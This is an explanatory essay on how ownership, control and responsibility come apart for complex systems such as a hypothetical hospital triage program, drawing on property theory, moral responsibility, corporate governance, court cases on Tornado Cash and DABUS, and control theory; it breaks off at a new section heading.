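# Ownership, Control and Responsibility for Complex Systems

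## What is being asked: ownership, control and responsibility

Ownership, control and responsibility are three relations between a person or organisation and a complex system, such as a machine or a company. Ownership is a set of legal and moral rights and duties over a thing, including the rights to possess, use and manage it. Control concerns what someone can make the thing do. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the results, which they can do in more than one way. Lawyers, philosophers, economists and engineers have written on parts of the subject, and for the last two decades much of the philosophical work has been about machines that rank, recommend or act with little supervision.

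People tend to treat ownership, control and responsibility as the same thing, which does little harm with simple tools. A cook who owns a knife also controls it and is responsible for a cut finger. The three are harder to equate in computer systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, users expect the owners and creators of a failed system to accept responsibility, while owners and creators reply that they had no control over how others used it. In replying this way, they accept that responsibility goes with control and deny only that they had control.

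### The triage case

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department uses a program that ranks waiting patients by urgency. The hospital owns the servers and a licensed copy of the program. Its managers choose the data feeds, such as pulse, blood pressure, age and past admissions, and set the threshold score above which a patient counts as urgent. An outside vendor trained the program on old patient records. A triage nurse calls patients in the order of the ranking. One evening the program ranks a patient near the bottom of the list, the nurse leaves that patient waiting, and the patient dies.

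Hospitals do use software of this general kind, and Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, examine how it unsettles the question of who is responsible for a clinical decision. One common line of reasoning settles the question in favour of the owner:

1. The hospital owns the system.
2. An owner has the right to decide how the system is used.
3. Whoever has that right has the power to steer the system.
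4. Whoever has that power is responsible for what the system does.
5. So the system's decisions are the hospital's decisions.

Lines 1 to 4 imply, at most, that the hospital is responsible for what the system does. Line 5 requires the further premise that whoever is responsible for what a system does also owns its decisions. People who reason this way rarely state this premise.

Each line of the argument can fail in a different way. The claim that the hospital owns the system is about legal title, and it could be false because a licence to use a copy may leave the vendor with most of the rights in the program. Ownership, on the legal scholar Tony Honoré's analysis, is a collection of separate rights and duties, so an owner's right to decide may be limited or missing. Someone with the right to steer a system may be unable to do so. Someone with power over a system may still not be responsible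 for it, because the power is of the wrong kind or because they could not have known its effects. Finally, "responsible" and "own" each have several senses, and the conclusion may not follow if either word changes meaning during the argument.

### System, input, process and outcome

A system is a set of connected parts that someone has marked off from its surroundings in order to study, run or regulate it. Where to draw the boundary is a choice. In the triage case, the system could be only the program on its servers, or it could also include the nurse, the rules of the ward and the managers who set the threshold. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a school of thought whose members prefer the wide boundary. For a self-driving car, they count the traffic environment and the legal and political arrangements around it as parts of the system.

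The choice of boundary affects whether we can infer from the hospital's ownership of the system that it is to blame for the death. If the system includes the nurse, the hospital does not own the system, because it does not own the nurse. If the system excludes the nurse, the hospital may own it, but then the system only produces a list, which causes no death unless someone acts on it. Anyone who starts with the narrower system and concludes that the hospital is to blame for the death has changed the boundary partway through the argument.

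An input is anything that enters the system from outside and can affect its behaviour. The patient's pulse is an input. So is the threshold, which the managers set once and which shapes every later ranking. Information that never enters the system cannot affect its decisions. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of a student who applies for a loan. A human adviser might learn of a special offer for students and take it into account, but an automated system with no place to enter student status will leave it out, however strong the case. Similarly, if the triage program has no field for skin colour, its ranking cannot reflect a nurse's observation that the patient has turned grey.

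The process is whatever turns inputs, together with the system's present state, into an output. In the triage program, it is the calculation that produces a score, and the vendor fixed most of it during training. The hospital can raise or lower the threshold without changing how the program calculates a score. An outcome is what happens in the world as a result, in this case a long wait and a death. The outcome also depends on the nurse, the number of other patients that evening and the course of the illness, so a person might have a lot of control over the output (a place near the bottom of a list) but little over the outcome.

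A system is opaque to someone who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell how, or on what grounds, it gets from one to the other. Opacity is relative to a person and comes in degrees. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, imagines a recruiter who understands her ranking software fairly well but cannot find out how it weighs a candidate's work experience against other skills. Some machine-learning systems are so opaque that even specialists cannot explain their outputs.

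### Rights, powers and two kinds of control

A right to decide obliges others to allow the decision, while a power to decide is the ability to put it into effect. If the hospital has the right to set the threshold, the vendor ought not to interfere, and a court may step in if it does. Right and power often go together, as when a manager types in a lower number and the program marks more patients as urgent. But suppose the hospital also has the right to insist that poverty never push a patient down the list. If the program infers poverty from patterns in past admissions, and no one on the staff can find where it does so, the hospital has that right but lacks the power to put it into effect. A night technician who knows the administrator's password has the power to switch off a data feed but no right to do so.

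Powers of this sort give a person causal control, the power to affect what happens by acting. Moral responsibility requires more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect. That person may not be to blame. A young child can also cause harm without meeting the general requirements for responsibility. The capacities the child lacks are different in kind from causal powers, so no amount of causal power makes up for them.

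Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, list three conditions for blame. The agent must be a moral agent, must have performed the act or caused the consequence, and must have known, or been in a position where it should have known, that the act or consequence was wrong or harmful. Being a moral agent involves moral control, their term for the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They chose the term to stay neutral between theories. In the best-known theory, the term is guidance control, which an agent has when an action comes from its own reasons-responsive mechanism. Someone who has apparently done wrong may still not be to blame. The nurse has a justification if she left the patient waiting to restart another patient's heart. She has an excuse if the screen froze and she could not have known. An exemption covers those who lack moral control altogether, such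 as small children and, on the usual view, the program.

Everyday judgements of responsibility may be similar. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* examines how observers judge a legal decision that a person reached with AI support. According to the study, people base their judgements only partly on causal contribution, and may also consider each party's authority, its duties, the consequences it could foresee and its chances to prevent the error.

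### Four senses of responsibility

"The hospital is responsible for its equipment" can mean only that the hospital has a duty to look after it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role-responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing distinguishes it from questions about who caused a harm and who must pay for it. The inference about the hospital concerns responsibility after the event, where the word is also ambiguous. In Kozlovski's example, a personnel executive, Herbert, rejects an applicant, April, and a panel investigates and finds him responsible for discrimination. The finding could mean that he deserves blame, that he owes an explanation, or that the rejection shows what sort of person he is.

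Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, separated these three meanings, extending a two-way distinction that Gary Watson had drawn in the 1990s. For Watson, an act is attributable to someone when it expresses that person's values and commitments. Zeiser asks "whose decision was it?", and the triage case has three candidates. The hospital's threshold reflects a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a patient in danger. The vendor's engineers chose what the program should predict, such as death within a day or the need for intensive care, and this is also a judgement about what matters. The order of treatment expresses the nurse's own values if she checks the ranking against her sense of who needs help, but this is harder to say if she simply works down the list.

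Answerability concerns who can explain and justify what happened. The managers can defend their threshold, and the vendor can defend its choice of training records. The nurse can explain why she trusted the ranking, but if she cannot tell how the program ranks patients, she cannot say why it ranked this patient near the bottom, which is presumably what the family wants to know.

Being accountable means being open to blame or sanction, and it usually requires control and knowledge. In another version of Herbert's story, he follows the recommendation of an accredited ranking program and has no reason to suspect its bias. Kozlovski reports the argument that Herbert is then not accountable, because he lacks the knowledge that blame requires. A nurse with good grounds for trusting the triage program could say the same. So could the managers if the vendor had assured them that the program was sound,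 but not if they had ignored complaints about it. Whether the vendor is accountable depends on what it could have learned by testing. When blame seems fitting but nobody meets the conditions for it, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Someone can also be accountable without being answerable. Zeiser points out that a person who relied on a black-box system may be unable to justify the resulting decision but still deserve blame for relying on the system carelessly.

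Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. Where the law requires fault, a standard analysis by the philosopher Joel Feinberg sets three conditions: the act caused the harm, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort the fault made likely. All three could be met if the vendor had trained the program only on adults and the patient was a child whose symptoms it scored too low. If the child died because a power cut stopped the servers, the vendor would still be at fault, but that fault would not have contributed to the death. The nurse might be liable for negligence if the patient collapsed in front of her and she kept to the list. Under strict liability the claimant need not prove fault, so the hospital might have to compensate the family even if nobody there had done anything wrong.

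Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, rejects this division and defends a unified account of moral responsibility. If there is only one kind of moral responsibility, and it consists in an act's reflecting a person's own judgement, then showing that the hospital is responsible for the ranking also shows that the ranking expresses the hospital's judgement. The last step of the inference then needs no further argument, but the step before it is much harder to establish, because the power to steer a system would have to guarantee that the system's output reflects the judgement of whoever steers it. On Shoemaker's division, the last step can fail even if the earlier steps hold, because the hospital can rightly be blamed for a decision that never expressed its values.

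### Three uses of "own"

The hospital owns its servers under property law, which means it has rights and duties regarding them and can transfer many of those rights by sale.

Philosophers of action also use "ownership" for a relation that cannot be bought. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action only if the mechanism, or process, that leads to it is their own. Whether it is their own depends partly on how they came to have it, and drugs, brainwashing or manipulation by someone else can prevent it from being theirs. If a colleague secretly drugs the nurse and the drug takes over her judgement, the process that produces her choices is no longer hers in this sense, even though nobody else has become its legal owner. Conversely, the hospital's legal ownership of a copy of the triage program does not by itself make the program's calculation the hospital's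 own mechanism.

Decisions can also be owned, and the comparison with property is an old one. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that what we call an owner in speaking of goods we call an author in speaking of actions. Someone who authorises another person to act on their behalf owns the act, though only as far as the authority extends. On this view, a manager who instructs the nurse to follow the ranking would own what she does within that instruction, whether or not the manager had any opinion about the patient. Hobbes counted hospitals, with churches and bridges, among the inanimate things that a master or overseer may represent but that cannot themselves author anything. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks instead treat organisations as agents whose procedures can produce decisions that no individual member directly supports. On their view, a hospital, understood as an organisation, can be a moral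 agent in its own right.

In Zeiser's sense, an agent owns a decision when the decision expresses the agent's judgement of what matters. An agent can authorise a decision without making such a judgement, so authorisation is not enough for ownership. An agent can also own a decision without owning any property. The nurse owns neither the servers nor the licence, but the decision to leave the patient waiting could still be hers.

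## What an owner has the right to decide

Tony Honoré's essay *Ownership* (1961) gives the standard list of an owner's rights and duties. Honoré observed that someone who owns an umbrella has much the same legal position in England, France, Russia and China, and he tried to describe that position in full. He found eleven parts, which he called the incidents of ownership. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* lists them all. Most give the owner control or a benefit, or impose a burden.

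| Incident | Group | What the owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Control | A claim that others leave the thing alone |
| Use | Control | A liberty to use it personally |
| Management | Control | A power to decide who else may use it, and how |
| Income | Benefit | A claim to the rents and profits from it |
| Capital | Benefit | A liberty to consume or destroy it, and a power to sell it |
| Security | Benefit | An immunity from expropriation |
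| Transmissibility | Benefit | A power to pass the title on |
| Absence of term | Benefit | A title that does not expire |
| No harmful use | Burden | A duty to prevent the thing from harming others |
| Liability to execution | Burden | Exposure to creditors, who can seize the thing for unpaid debts |
| Residuary character | Control and benefit | Rights that return when a lease or licence ends |

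The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between people, which he separated using terms that include claim, liberty, power and immunity. One person has a claim against another when the other owes them a duty. A person has a liberty to do something when they owe nobody a duty not to do it. A power is the legal ability to change people's duties and liberties, as a seller does in transferring a title. An immunity is protection against someone else's power. In *Property and Business*, Van der Vossen applies the four terms to a car. A thief violates the owner's claim. Someone who wrongfully stops the owner from driving denies a liberty, legislators who forbid a sale take away a power, and a government that wrongfully expropriates the car violates an immunity.

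Hohfeld's powers are legal rather than causal. Someone whose car is at the bottom of a lake can still sell it. A thief with the keys can drive a car anywhere but normally cannot give a buyer good title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and may close it whatever the effect on the town. If her employees occupy the factory and keep it running, she loses causal control of it but none of her rights. She can call the police, who will evict them.

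Every relation in Hohfeld's scheme holds between people. An owner's rights give other people duties to keep away, ask permission or pay rent, but give the thing itself none. This hardly matters with an umbrella, which does nothing by itself. But if the triage program ranks patients in a way the hospital's managers dislike, their property rights may give them a complaint against a technician who tampered with it, but not against the program itself.

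The hospital has the full set of rights over its servers but far fewer over its copy of the program, which it only licenses. A typical licence allows a customer to run the software until the term ends, but not to change the code or sell copies.

Later theorists have mostly dropped the duty to prevent harm from Honoré's list. Jeremy Waldron objected that the duty has nothing to do with ownership, since nobody may stab a neighbour, whoever owns the knife. On this view, an owner who lets a machine hurt someone has broken a duty that everybody has. David Faraci and a co-author argue, however, that owners are morally responsible for damage their property causes when, and because, their taking ownership increased the risk to others. For example, someone who buys an old quarry and bars everyone from it increases the risk if the neighbours would have noticed that a wall was about to give way. The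 vendor may be in a similar position if its copyright and trade secrets prevent hospital staff from inspecting the program. Because this responsibility comes from taking ownership, an owner can have it without having decided anything about what the machine did.

### Which rights matter most

Honoré did not mean his list of the incidents of ownership as a strict definition. How much control follows from ownership depends on which incidents are central, and theorists disagree about that.

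Bundle theorists think that no incident is essential. They use "property" as a name for whatever collection of rights lawmakers have given someone over a thing, and these collections vary so much that we learn little from the name. A patent holder has different rights from a car owner, and a landlord with a mortgage has different rights from one without. In 1980 the legal scholar Thomas Grey argued that lawyers could do without the word "property" in technical discussion. If several people hold different rights over one thing, a bundle theorist sees no point in asking which of them is the real owner. On this view, we can't tell what control a hospital has over a system it owns until someone lists the hospital's rights.

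Critics reply that people who own umbrellas do have much the same rights everywhere. Van der Vossen thinks this dispute confuses particular property rights with systems of property. Any one of the usual rights of ownership may be missing in a particular case, as when the owner of a nature reserve may do very little with the land. But a society in which people generally could not use things, exclude others from them or exchange them would have no system of property. If he is right, owners usually have some rights of control, but calling someone an owner does not establish that she has them. Even someone who clearly owns a thing may have only part of the right to decide what happens to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the owner of a historic building who may use it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not demolish it. If officials took over enough of her other decisions,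 she would be more like the building's steward than its owner.

Other theorists treat the right to exclude as central. Thomas Merrill argued in *Property and the Right to Exclude* (1998) that people have property in a valuable resource if and only if they have the right to exclude others from it. James Penner, in *The Idea of Property in Law* (1997), starts from everyone else's duty. Someone walking through a car park must leave the cars alone, and can do so without knowing who owns them or what the owners want. Penner thinks that the owners' interest in using their cars explains this duty, but the duty is only to keep off. A right to exclude is therefore a right to control access. The hospital can forbid anyone to run the program on its servers, but this right gives it no say over how the program ranks patients.

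Larissa Katz argues in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Property Law* (2008) that an owner is special in having the authority to set the agenda for a thing, rather than the right to exclude others from it. A farmer who owns a field decides whether to plant wheat or keep sheep, and other people's uses have to fit in with that decision. The farmer cannot exclude a neighbour who has a right of way across the field, but still owns it.

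Of these legal accounts, Katz's best supports the claim that owners decide what a system does. The hospital may reserve its servers for triage and forbid their use for billing. But an owner's agenda takes effect through people who understand it and adjust what they do. A nurse can fit her work to the hospital's purposes, but the program runs the calculation that training produced, regardless of them.

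Economists reached a related idea by asking why one firm would buy another when the two could sign a contract instead. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart start from the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every situation. They distinguish specific rights over an asset, which the contract assigns, from residual rights of control, which cover everything the contract leaves open. They define the owner as whoever has the residual rights.

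In their model, residual control matters because it affects how the parties bargain later. Suppose the hospital can spend 70 now on preparing its staff and records for the triage program, before anyone knows what changes the program will need. With the right change, the program will be worth 100. If the two sides split equally whatever they gain by cooperating, the hospital gets

*h* + ½(100 − *h* − *v*),

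where *h* is what the hospital could get without the vendor's cooperation and *v* is what the vendor could get without the hospital's. Let *v* be zero. If the vendor has residual control, the hospital can only run the old version, worth 20. It gets 20 + 40 = 60, which is less than the 70 it would have to spend, so it does not prepare. If the hospital has residual control, it can make a rough version of the change itself, worth 80. It then gets 80 + 10 = 90, and the preparation is worth the cost.

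Giving the hospital residual control also weakens the vendor's bargaining position, so the vendor has less reason to invest in improving the program. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should tend to go to the side whose investment matters more.

On this account, owning a thing implies control over it, but in the model the owner's choice takes effect immediately. Suppose a hospital held every residual right over a program, but no one there could find where the program infers poverty. The hospital would have what the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call formal authority without real authority.

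The philosopher John Christman, in *The Myth of Property* (1994), argues that ownership consists of two sets of rights with separate justifications. Control rights are rights to possess, use, manage and dispose of a thing, and they protect the owner's independence. Income rights are rights to gain from trading it or hiring it out. How much an owner gains depends on what other people want and can pay, so Christman thinks a society could redistribute this income without interfering with anyone's control over their own things. Under his division, a person could also receive the income from a thing without controlling it.

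### Shareholders without control

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), argued that many American shareholders were in this position. They defined control as the actual power to select a company's board of directors, and asked who had it in the 200 largest American companies outside banking at the start of 1930. In 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the total wealth, they found no shareholder with a large enough stake to dominate and concluded that the managers were in control. In another 21%, with 22% of the wealth, someone with a small stake kept control through a legal device such as non-voting stock or a chain of holding companies. Majority or near-complete owners controlled only 11%, with 6% of the wealth.

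The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad had about a third of one per cent of the stock. When ownership was this widely spread, shareholders seldom attended meetings. Most either signed the voting forms the managers sent them or threw the forms away, so the managers could in effect choose their own successors.

Some of these figures rest on thin evidence. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in 1974 that Berle and Means had enough information to place only 22% of the companies definitely under management control and had presumed it for the others. In *Control and Its Discontents* (2025), Fisch and Davidoff Solomon note that controlling shareholders are more common in the United States than people suppose. But even a few clear cases of owners without control are enough to show that ownership does not guarantee control.

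Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public in 2026. It applied to do so on October 26 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock in the filing. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry economic rights and one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% on almost everything that shareholders decide. It has no economic rights, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company they own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, holds one Class T share, also without economic rights, and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N shares, which have the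 same economic rights as Class A but almost no votes.

In the filing, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had still sold 1.127 billion of these shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this will not reduce the voting power of the Class F share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the co-founders to run the company largely through that share, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The Class F share lapses when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

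Strictly, no shareholder owns Anthropic's computers or models, because the company is a legal person and owns them itself. A Class A holder owns shares, which she can sell and can keep others from taking. In Christman's terms, she has income rights in the business but hardly any control rights. For a bundle theorist, that description of her rights leaves nothing more to explain. Under Grossman and Hart's definition, the owners are the people who decide what the company's contracts leave open, and these are the directors and those who elect them. Oddly, this makes the holders of the F and T shares look more like owners of the business than the investors who paid $93.5 billion, although the F and T shares carry no claim to the profits.

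The number of votes does not always settle who has control either. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla with 21.9% of its voting stock, at least where his own pay was concerned, because of his influence over the board, and cancelled his $55.8 billion pay package. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon think courts should be slower to impose legal duties on shareholders for this kind of influence. In 2025 Delaware's legislators narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder, so that someone with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now needs at least a third of the votes to qualify. Later that year the state's supreme court restored the pay package, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. *The Three Faces of Control* (Lipton, 2021) suggests that the meaning of control may depend on the reason for asking, so courts could treat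 someone as a controlling shareholder for some purposes and not others.

### Software that no one can change

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. The programs pool users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell who withdrew what. North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen money, and in 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under a 1977 statute that lets it block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Several users sued.

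In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. The judges reasoned that the statute covers only property, that property ordinarily means something a person can own, and that an owner can exclude others. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently prevented anyone from altering or deleting the core programs. Afterwards nobody, including the developers, could stop anyone from using them. Even under the sanctions, North Korean users could withdraw their money. The judges concluded that nobody could own these programs and that the Treasury therefore could not block them as property.

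The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services of any kind. The judges said that these programs are not contracts, although programmers call them "smart contracts", because a contract requires an agreement between at least two parties and there is nobody behind the programs to agree to anything. They said the programs are not services either, because a service is work that someone does and these are tools. They left it to Congress to extend the statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

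Nobody could alter the Tornado Cash programs, so nobody could keep others from using them. The judges did not hold that people can own only what they can alter. The owner of a diamond may be unable to change it but can lock it in a safe. Losing the ability to exclude others does not always end ownership. Jennifer still owns her factory during the occupation, partly because the police can give it back to her, whereas nobody could give anyone control of the Tornado Cash programs.

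The court's reasoning fits the exclusion theory best. Katz's account and Grossman and Hart's lead to the same result, because nobody can set an agenda for the programs and no decisions about them are left to make. A bundle theorist could disagree, since lawmakers might give someone a right to income from the programs without a right to control them. If the court was right, a thing can be owned only if somebody could control it, which is a far weaker claim than that whoever owns a thing controls it.

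### Inventions that come from a machine

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built a machine called DABUS and applied in 2018 for British patents on two products, a food container and a flashing emergency light. He said that DABUS had invented both without human help, named it as the inventor, and claimed the patents for himself because he owned the machine.

The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Under the Patents Act 1977, the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, and anyone else needs a rule of law or an agreement that gives it to them. The judges held that an inventor must be human. DABUS therefore had no right that it could pass on to Thaler, so he needed a rule that gave him the right directly.

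Thaler relied on accession, the doctrine that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, such as a cow's calf or an orchard's apples. He argued that the inventions were the fruits of DABUS in the same way. The judges answered that accession applies when one tangible thing produces another, and that they knew of no principle that would extend it to inventions. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Arnold had explained the limit by saying that only one person at a time can have exclusive possession of an apple, and it makes sense to give it to the owner of the tree. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so nobody has exclusive possession of it. Similarly, someone who lends a friend a camera does not normally own the copyright in the friend's photographs.

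Thaler did not claim to have made the inventions himself using DABUS as a tool. The judges said the case might well have gone differently if he had. His right to the patents would then have depended on his own contribution to the inventions, and someone who had only borrowed DABUS could have made the same contribution.

Thaler lost in the United States as well. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that only a human being can be an inventor, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture generated by another of his machines, arguing in part that he was entitled to it because he owned the machine. The trial judge in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* ruled that without a human author there was no copyright to own. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025 that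 an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which ended the litigation.

All these judges were interpreting statutes that legislators could change, so their rulings cannot settle whether a machine's decisions are morally its owner's. The rulings do count against the simple argument that the decisions are the owner's because whatever a machine produces belongs to its owner, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Thaler had every right of control on Honoré's list over DABUS. He could exclude others from it, decide what to use it for and charge people to use it, but he had no title to what it invented.

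### Makers who keep control after the sale

People who buy connected devices often own them while the maker keeps much of the control. Tesla used to sell some cars with software that let drivers use only part of the battery, although they owned all of it. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, the company temporarily unlocked the rest remotely so that people could drive further from the storm. In 2016 Nest, a sister company of Google, shut down the servers behind the Revolv hub, a device costing about $300 that controlled home lights and locks, and every hub stopped working. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker John Deere in January 2025, alleging that it withheld the full version of its repair software from farmers, so that they had to take many repairs to Deere's dealers.

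These makers have causal control because the device depends on their software or servers. They often have legal rights too, since the buyer owns the hardware but has only a licence for the software, usually on terms that let the maker change it. A bundle theorist would say the buyer and the maker each hold part of the bundle. The exclusion theory gives more weight to the buyer, because the buyer can keep everyone else out of the car or off the tractor, though the buyer can't keep out the maker's updates. On Grossman and Hart's definition, the maker still owns the software after the sale if the terms let the maker decide anything about it that the terms don't settle. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive uses the term "the manufacturer's control" for such cases.

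The triage program could work in the same way. Suppose the vendor sends out an update that gives less weight to a patient's age, and the hospital's servers install it automatically. The program would then put patients in a different order, even though what the hospital owns had not changed.

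## What it takes to control a system's inputs, processes and outcomes

A right to decide how a system works does not guarantee the power to steer it, although people who say that the triage program's decisions are the hospital's usually assume it does. Engineers, organisation theorists and economists have studied what that power requires, and some of their results are exact. Someone who controls a system's inputs can still be unable to steer the process inside it, and even complete knowledge of that process may not enable them to bring about the outcome they want.

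### Steering a system and seeing inside it

Engineers describe many systems by a list of numbers called the state, which includes everything about the system's present condition that matters for its future. In the simplest models the state changes in steps, according to two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, *u*(*t*) is the input, and *y*(*t*) is the measured output. The matrix *A* describes how the state would change without any input, *B* how the input affects the state, and *C* how the output depends on the state. Someone who controls only the inputs can choose *u* but cannot change *A*, *B* or *C*.

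The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced two properties of such systems in 1960, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. It is observable if someone who knows the matrices and the inputs can work out the starting state from a finite run of outputs. When the state consists of *n* numbers, there is a test for each property:

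controllable if and only if rank (*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*) = *n*

observable if and only if rank (*C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, stacked as rows) = *n*

The rank is the number of independent directions among the columns or rows. The latest input pushes the state in the direction *B*, and by then the input before it has pushed the state in the direction *AB*. If there are fewer than *n* independent directions, the inputs cannot reach every state. Each row in the observability test gives one equation for the starting state, and solving for its *n* unknowns takes *n* independent equations.

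Suppose the hospital owns two outbuildings, a workshop and an archive. The state is how many degrees warmer each building is than the outside air. Every hour the workshop keeps half its extra warmth and the archive keeps nine tenths, and no heat passes between them. *A* is then a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.9.

In one arrangement, a unit heats or cools only the workshop, and the hospital's only display shows the sum of the two figures. So *B* = (1, 0) and *C* = (1, 1). *B* and *AB* are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), which lie in the same direction, so the rank is 1 and the staff can steer only the workshop. *C* and *CA* are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.9), which lie in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the staff can infer both temperatures. If the unit is off and the display reads 10 and then 7 an hour later, each building must have started 5 degrees above the outside air. The staff can predict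 that the archive will go from 5 to 4.5 and then to 4.05, but they cannot use the unit to change those figures.

In another arrangement, the unit acts equally on both buildings, and the only thermometer is in the workshop. Now *B* = (1, 1) and *C* = (1, 0). *B* and *AB* are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.9), so the rank is 2 and the staff can steer both temperatures with a single control. If both buildings start at the outside temperature and the staff want only the archive to be 4 degrees warmer, they can heat both buildings by 10 degrees and cool both by 5 an hour later. But *C* and *CA* are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the rank is 1, and the staff cannot work out the archive's temperature from any series of workshop readings. If the archive started an unknown *s* degrees above the outside temperature, the same two steps would leave it 4 + 0.81*s* degrees above.

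The two arrangements look identical to someone who tests them from outside. If both buildings start at the outside temperature and the staff add one degree of heat, the later readings in both are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, as they would be without an archive. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Friedland's *Controllability and Observability* gives an example with four variables, one for each combination of affected or unaffected by the input and visible or invisible in the output. Only the variable that is both affected and visible contributes to the measured response. So a hospital that tests a program by entering invented patients and checking the rankings may miss parts of the process.

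Controllability is also weaker than what people usually mean by control, because the definition puts no limit on the size of the inputs. If the archive kept 51% of its warmth each hour instead of 90%, the rank would still be 2, but the staff would have to add 400 degrees of heat and then take out 200 to warm the archive alone by 4 degrees. The definition also doesn't require that anyone can keep the system in the state they have put it in. Once the archive is at 4 degrees and the workshop at 0, no setting of the unit will hold both there for another hour. The unit can hold the two steady only if the archive is five times as far above the outside temperature as the workshop is.

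The rank tests do not apply directly to the triage program, because it is not linear and nobody at the hospital knows what its equivalent of *A* is. But even though the hospital owns both outbuildings, the unit and the display outright, it lacks control of the archive in one arrangement and knowledge of it in the other. Ownership does help indirectly, because the hospital may put a second heater in the archive, which changes *B*, or a second thermometer, which changes *C*. The hospital's licence for the triage program does not allow such changes.

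### How many responses a controller needs

Outcomes also depend on events that nobody in charge has chosen, such as a bus crash or a broken sensor. W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He asked how well a regulator can keep outcomes steady when such disturbances occur. His answer, the law of requisite variety, relies mostly on counting. He published it in 1956 and returned to it in *Variety, Constraint, and the Law of Requisite Variety* (1968).

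Suppose a duty manager faces eight equally likely disturbances. She can see which one has occurred, but she can only raise or lower the program's threshold. The letters in the table stand for different outcomes.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Lower the threshold | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

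If she raises the threshold for disturbances 1 to 4 and lowers it for 5 to 8, the outcome is always a, b, c or d. No other policy leaves fewer than four possibilities. With two responses to eight disturbances, she has to give the same response to at least four of them, and in this table the same response never leads to the same outcome twice. In general, under that assumption,

number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

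The law has a second form that measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely disturbances amount to three bits, and a choice between two responses can remove at most one of them, so at least two remain. To guarantee a single outcome, the manager would need eight responses, one to produce that outcome for each disturbance, and she would have to know which disturbance had occurred. If she didn't know and always raised the threshold, all eight outcomes would remain possible.

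This table would gain a row only if there were another setting that somebody could actually change, so a contract that lets the hospital decide anything about the program does not add one.

Many real responses break the assumption that the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. If the manager switches the program off, there is no ranking and the nurses have to judge for themselves, whichever data feed has failed. She can prevent every bad ranking without understanding any of them, although she loses the good ones too. The off switch is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a controller must be as complex as the thing it controls, which is how people often shorten Ashby's law.

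### Whether a good controller must be a model

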